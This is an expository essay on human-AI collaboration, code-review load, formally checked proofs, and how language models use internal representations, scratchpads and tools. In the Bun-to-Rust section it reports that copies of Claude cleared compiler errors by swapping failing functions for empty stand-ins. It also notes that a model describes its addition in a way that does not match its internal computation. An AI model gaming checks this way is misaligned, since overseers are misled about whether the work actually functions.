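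In one of the experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Someone who overruled it on 20 reviews out of 100, and was right about 8 of them, would lower the score from 73 to 69. To improve on the AI's score, people have to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it, which they can't do if they don't know when it is likely to be wrong.

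Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, but later work has found a similar problem. In a randomized trial that Ethan Goh and his colleagues published in October 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual sources, although GPT-4 scored about 92% on its own when the researchers wrote the instructions. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or rejected its good answers, so the loss could have come from translating the problem into the tool or from translating the results back.

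Chess used to be the best-known example of people and computers doing better together. In 2005, the website Playchess held a tournament that let people use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov, who had promoted this kind of chess since 1998, wrote that teams had also beaten the strongest computers playing alone. He thought the two amateurs won because they were so good at getting their programs to analyze the right positions deeply.

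Such teams probably would not beat the best programs today. Programs have become far stronger, so a person has few mistakes left to correct and is usually wrong to overrule them. In correspondence chess, where players may consult any program and take days over a move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. A person might still steer the search slightly better than the program does, but only a large contest on equal hardware could show it. People improved on the programs' play while they were still better at part of the task, which fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' results.

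### Twice as much code to review

Programmers now have to judge a tool's output every day. In most companies, a programmer submits a change to a program as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests.

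Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Company-wide changes other than AI may have caused part of this rise. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI led developers to write 1.46 times as many pull requests. Their method can't rule out that developers changed other habits when they started using AI, and the company was an unusually favorable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

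The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the reviews changed:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

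The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved the extra ones without commenting. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Since the total had tripled, the number that no person reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold.

This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. But these measures would miss slower harm, such as code becoming harder to change because nobody understands it.

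The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At 180%, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

If a shortage of reviewers explained this gap, finished code should pile up awaiting approval. This hardly happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of pull requests eventually merged fell only from 91% to 85%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but a fixed delay postpones each change without reducing how many are merged each month. The company avoided a larger backlog by letting people review less.

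Checking doesn't seem to delay much open-source software either. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79% of the merged pull requests written with AI received no review or comment from anyone other than their author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found much more reviewing, so the two must have covered very different projects. In its data, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight, which suggests that it came from a minority who submitted many pull requests. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without AI.

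Other causes of the gap seem at least as likely. Faster coding doesn't much speed up deciding what to build, testing how the parts work together or choosing when to release it. Developers may also use AI for experiments they never meant to release, or put more changes into each release. Downloads depend on what users want, and doubling the number of programs doesn't give people more time to use them. A company could test whether a shortage of reviewers is holding back releases by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and seeing whether those teams release more software than the others.

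On current evidence, human checking explains little of the gap between coding and releases. Developers handled the extra code mainly by merging code they understood less well, much as Gray and Fu's participants relied on memory instead of looking things up.

### Results that are cheap to check

Defenders of tools can reply that people don't need to follow how a tool reached its result if they can check the result. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8,051, regardless of how the numbers were found.

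The same is true of many results in chemistry. Suppose a program suggests 1,000 molecules that might bind to a protein, for reasons no chemist can follow. The laboratory makes the 20 most promising and measures how tightly each binds. If one binds well, the chemist can develop it without knowing why the program chose it. Structure predictors are similarly useful when an experiment can confirm the predicted shape. But an experiment tests only what it was designed to measure. Tight binding doesn't show that a molecule is safe to swallow, and if it turns out to be poisonous, a chemist who knew why it bound would have a better idea of which part to change.

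Formal proofs are a good example. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. If Lean accepts the proof, mathematicians can be almost certain that the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if the proof is thousands of lines long and nobody has read it.

They still have to read the theorem, though, because whoever translated it into Lean may have made a mistake like the one about students and professors. In Lean, for example, subtracting 7 from 5 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, since natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can state a theorem she didn't intend, and Lean will check its proof just as strictly. Reading one statement carefully is much less work than reading a long proof, so formal proofs reduce the work of translation but don't eliminate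 it.

### What a checked proof leaves to understand

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

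The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error ruined the main argument of one and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. Infobae's later article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

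Putting all the results into Lean would deal with most of these errors, but mathematicians had other complaints. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of its author who found one of his favorite problems among those solved and could not understand the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than others did, and Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the release the start of a new era.

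The senior colleague would have learned from a Lean proof that the solution to his favorite problem was right, but not what idea made it work. Mathematicians want to know the idea because it may solve other problems or show that two subjects are connected. Someone who needs the theorem only as a step in her own proof can do without the idea, just as a biologist can use a protein structure she could not have predicted.

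People also have to decide which results deserve attention. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. The list of summaries alone ran to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called it overwhelming. A proof checker can't make this choice for them, because a true theorem may still be of no interest to anyone.

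If a mathematician needs a week to understand one manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 years of full-time work. A hundred mathematicians could do it in seven or eight weeks if each could read any of the manuscripts, but few can read far outside their own fields. The model could also write hundreds more in the meantime.

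## How far AI systems themselves rely on external tools

Current AI systems only partly fit the comparisons so far, in which the AI has the right internal representation and the person has to work through a screen and a keyboard. These systems have some specialized representations that nobody designed, including one for numbers. But for much of their work they write notes, run programs and look things up, as people do.

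### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which changes it. The layers' settings, called weights, come from training the model to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. Because nobody programs the layers to do arithmetic, researchers who want to know how a model adds have to examine its internal workings after training.

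Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this with three models of six to eight billion weights each. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several dials. In their formula, a model's list for the number *a* is roughly a fixed combination of nine quantities:

*a*, together with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

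Each cosine and sine together give the position of a hand on a dial that has *T* steps to a full turn. To add two numbers, the model in effect starts with the hand at the first number and turns it by the second. For 36 + 59, the dials work like this:

| Steps on the dial | Hand for 36 | Hand for 59 | Hand for the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
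| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |

The dials make up for one another's weaknesses. On the 100-step dial, neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error could turn 95 into 94 or 97. On the ten-step dial they are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is easy to read, but this dial doesn't show the tens. If the 100-step dial shows only that the answer is between 91 and 99, a last digit of 5 leaves 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials because they are more accurate than a line alone, much as people calculate with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

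To check that GPT-J uses the dials, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its list for that number with one built from the formula for the right number. This moved GPT-J's answer toward the right sum nearly as much as copying in its own full list for the right number did. The researchers could not determine exactly how the layers turn the hands, and they note that other models may add differently.

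*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. According to a review of the paper, one part of the model becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers that end in 5 more likely. This works like an entry in a memorized table. An earlier study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that some parts of a model estimated the size of the answer while others worked out exact properties, such as whether it was even.

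When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added 36 and 59, it describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This explanation comes from its training text and doesn't match its internal computation, which it can't report any more than people can report how their own vision works.

These addition modules came from ordinary training on text, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected modules to come from designers or from an AI that deliberately redesigned itself.

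The modules that language models learn for addition are less reliable than a calculator. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and all three did worse with larger numbers. These models date from 2021 to 2024, and newer, larger models are much better at arithmetic, so the error rates are out of date. But a learned module still can't guarantee a correct answer, unlike a calculator, which is right about every sum that fits on its display.

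### Written steps as scratch paper

Single-pass arithmetic is also limited because a model does a fixed amount of work for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the text goes through all 28 once per token, however hard the question is. This may be enough for 36 + 59 but not for 735 × 278. If the model first writes down the partial products 5,880, 51,450 and 147,000, it can work on one at a time and read all three back when it adds them. Researchers call these written steps a scratchpad or a chain of thought. Most leading models now write long reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it.

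Written steps do for a model what paper does for a person doing long multiplication. The weights don't store an intermediate result such as 5,880, so the model has to read it from the text. Reading it is easy for the model because it can draw on all the earlier text at once when it writes the next token, while a person has to look from one part of the page to another. The steps also need no translation, because the model's input and output are already text. But every step uses tokens, and a model can take in only a limited number at a time.

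### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A tool call lets a model use a program that doesn't share its weaknesses. The model writes a request in a set format, the software around it runs the request and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. For example, if a user asks where someone was born, the model can write a request containing the word "birthplace" and the person's name. A database returns "Germany", which the model puts into a sentence. The model still has to translate the question into the database's format.

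Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, worked out when this is better than storing the facts in the weights. Their argument is a matter of counting. If a model has *P* weights and each weight holds *b* bits, there are at most 2^(*bP*) ways to set the weights. A type of model that can learn any collection of facts needs at least one setting for each possible collection. For *N* people, this means

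*P* ≥ (*N*/*b*) × Σ log₂ *V*ₐ,

where *V*ₐ is the number of possible values for each attribute, such as birthplace, and the sum covers all the attributes.

In the experiments, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Specifying all four for one person takes about 31 bits. Earlier research suggests that language models store about 2 bits per weight in practice, so storing these facts would take about 16 weights per person, or about 16 million weights for a million people.

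With a database, the model doesn't have to grow as people are added. Houliston and colleagues prove that eight blocks of layers are enough, and that the number of weights depends only on the number of attributes. The model has to recognize which attribute the user wants, copy the name into the request and copy out the answer, which it can do even for a name it has never seen.

Houliston and colleagues then trained very small models with and without a database for looking up facts. Without one, a model needed about eight more weights for each extra fact to get at least 95% of its answers right. With one, the number of weights needed stopped rising at around 1,000 facts. Below that point, the models with a database memorized the facts instead of looking them up, and did badly when given a different database. The researchers also report that teaching existing language models to look facts up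 worked better than training new facts into them, and did less harm to their other abilities.

The proofs assume that the questions follow fixed patterns and that the database is always right. They also show only that a suitable model exists, not that training will find it. The more important assumption for built-in representations is that the facts are arbitrary. A person's name doesn't reveal her birthday, so a model has to store each birthday separately. Addition is different because one method with four dials and a line covers all 10,000 sums. A codic cortex would likewise depend on regularities in code, so a proof about arbitrary facts doesn't count against it.

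Looking things up also helps only when the model can identify what to look up. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can generalize from facts they have learned by rote, so a fact stored in the weights may be useful for more than answering the question it was learned with.

### What running code adds to reasoning

Many models can also write a short program, run it and read the result. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that this lets a model reach solutions it would practically never reach using text alone. They consider a tool that gives a random but fixed *m*-bit answer to each question. A model that can call the tool gets the answer every time, while one without it has to guess, with a 1 in 2^*m* chance of being right, or about one in a million at 20 bits. The proof is sound, but it has little bearing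 on mathematics, because nobody could work out the tool's answers by reasoning.

Lin and Xu's argument about length is more useful. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write, and no more if the limit is a billion. If writing out each check took ten tokens, checking ten million numbers in text would take 100 million. The models in their experiments could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, enough for about 1,600 checks. So whatever the limit on length, there are some problems on which a model can use a particular method only by running it as a program.

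Lin and Xu's proof compares the same method in two forms, and it counts tokens but not the time the program takes to run. A model without the tool might find a better method. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, for example, it can calculate *n*(*n* + 1)/2 instead of adding them one by one. The proof therefore does not rule out the benefit that Larkin and Simon saw in a good diagram, which is that it brings the right idea to mind.

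Lin and Xu also trained the model Qwen3-8B to solve competition problems using Python. They compared it with a text-only version on 512 very hard problems, allowing 256 attempts at each. 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the version with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. Python helped even with problems that called for insight more than calculation, with a gain of about 9%. In one case, the model guessed a value from a simple example, tested it numerically on others, and then set about proving it with algebra. However, the text-only version appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra training, so the training may explain some of the difference.

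The trained model didn't use Python much. On problems from a 2025 contest, it ran code 1.3 times per problem on average and wrote about 4,000 tokens before the first run. Lin and Xu then changed the training to favor early use of code. After that change, the model ran code 3.3 times per problem and started after about 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy on these problems hardly changed.

Models can also use tools too much. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports that models tend to call tools more than necessary when training rewards them only for completing tasks. By contrast, Gray and Fu's human participants skipped useful checks because a click took effort. How often a model checks depends largely on what its training rewarded, so it can check too often or too rarely.

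### The same model with better access to its own work

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and stores its notes. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system for managing long tasks, which also saves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long.

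ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% on the Standard harness to 99.9% on OpenAI's system. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's system than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Where both harnesses led to a solution, runs on OpenAI's system were 3.66 times as fast and used about half as many tokens.

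OpenAI had looked for the cause two months earlier, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It kept its past moves and some brief notes, but lost the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Saving the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra also support it.

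A person would have similar trouble with a long puzzle if someone took away her scratch paper after every move and left her only a few short notes. Whether the saved reasoning is part of Astra's mind is debatable, as with Otto's notebook, but Astra does much worse without it. These results are only about memory, since neither harness gave Astra a specialized representation of the games.

Astra made its own notation and tools. In a game about mechanisms of adjustable length, its notes included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a private shorthand in which 8 and 10 stood for colors. On another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a small program to navigate a maze. It then wrote others to handle fights and moving guards, and one to compare its predictions with what had happened. Astra developed a usable notation during a game, much faster than the centuries people took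 to develop algebra, though its subject was far simpler.

ARC Prize also found that Astra, running on OpenAI's system at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the human players had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, so the comparison was partly between an AI with notes and people without them. ARC Prize could test how much the notes matter by giving new players pencil and paper.

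### How compilers and tests guided a million lines of code

Yudkowsky proposed the codic cortex for programming, and AI systems now do a lot of programming with the tools that human programmers use. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used many copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate all of it into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which also owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he describes in detail what went wrong.

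Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes that Zig's accepts, such as using memory after releasing it. Claude wrote the entire translation before any of it worked. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's software divided among 64 copies of Claude. At ten minutes per error, a programmer would need about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, to fix them. The changes Sumner shows for this stage all date from a single day.

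A program can compile without working. At one point, copies of Claude got rid of errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stand-ins. Bun's test suite was a better check, because it makes over a million comparisons between what Bun does and what it should do. The tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the project's success. Two days after the first full run of the tests, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

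Running the compiler took long enough to matter, even for an AI. Sumner told the copies of Claude not to run it themselves, because it was slow and they got in one another's way. Instead, his software ran it once for each part of the program and saved the errors to a file for them to work through. The argument for built-in modules assumes that hard problems take many exchanges with a tool and that these exchanges can't be combined into one batch, but in this case thousands of them could be.

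The finished translation still contained 19 known faults that the compiler and the tests had missed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does different things. In one case, a line checked a condition and also updated a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but the matching line in Rust is left out of the version released to users, so the list was not updated there. The two Fibonacci programs were the opposite case, since they gave the same results despite looking different. An AI with a good codic cortex should have noticed that the Zig and Rust lines did different things.

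But Claude didn't rely on tools for everything. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume it was wrong, and found faults in code that compiled without errors, including one that would have released the same memory twice. To find such faults by reading, Claude must have learned something about how code behaves, although this doesn't show whether it recognizes them immediately or reasons its way to them.

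Human engineers could have used the same compiler and tests, but the AI could act on far more of their output in a day. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000. Nobody repeated the project without the compiler's list of errors or without the tests, so his account doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What a tool call costs an AI

If both people and AI work through tools, they share the specialized representations but differ in how long they take to use them. In the earlier example, a person thinks for 2 seconds per step and spends 20 seconds on each consultation. Suppose an AI thinks at the same speed and must also call the tool, but takes only 2 seconds to write the request and read the answer. These figures are again only illustrative.

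| How often they consult the tool | Person's time per step | AI that calls the tool | AI with a built-in module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 steps | 2.2 seconds | 2.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Once in 5 steps | 6 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| At every step | 22 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |

When one step in five requires a consultation, the AI that calls the tool is 2.5 times as fast as the person. A built-in module would raise this only to 3 times, so most of the advantage comes from quick access to the tool. When every step requires a consultation, the module would double the AI's speed, from 5.5 times the person's to 11 times.

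If tool calls took little compute, an AI could also use them to check the 1,000 possible shortcuts that the programmer in the earlier example sensibly ignored, so it wouldn't need a built-in module to check them.

### Turning a tool into a skill

An AI can also learn from a tool until it needs the tool less. Some research on this only removes the need for the model to read a tool's instructions. *ParaTool* moves tool descriptions from the text a model reads into its weights, because long descriptions make each request more expensive and can lead to more mistakes. *TInR* (2026) similarly trains knowledge of a large set of tools into models. In both cases, the model still needs to call the tools.

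In "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024), Anian Ruoss and his colleagues at Google DeepMind used the chess program Stockfish, which searches through possible moves and replies, to evaluate the positions from ten million games. They then trained a network of 270 million weights, of the same general type as a language model, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. Choosing moves without any search, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

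This is close to what Yudkowsky imagined for Kasparov. The network had never searched, but it had learned from so many of Stockfish's searches that it could often pick a good move from the position alone. Training had transferred much of Stockfish's skill to the network, though it remained the weaker player.

Children who learn the mental abacus do something similar, but each child has to practice separately, whereas anyone who has a trained network's weights can copy them.

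Designers can also put a skill into a model directly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and copied its weights into a larger one. They then trained the larger model on a mix of questions, 80% of them subtraction, and it used the copied weights for both addition and subtraction. The larger model did only arithmetic, so it is uncertain how well a large language model would use weights added this way.

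The experiments on facts and on chess each compare an ability inside a model with the same ability outside it, and their results differ. For arbitrary facts, the outside database did better as soon as there were more facts than a small model could hold. For chess, where positions have much in common, a network could learn most of the skill and then play without the tool. But Ruoss and his colleagues compared their network with Stockfish playing alone, and never let the network consult Stockfish. None of these studies tests the same process both inside and outside the same model on increasingly hard problems. Quirke and colleagues had half of such a test, and could have completed it by letting an identical model call the addition model as an outside program.
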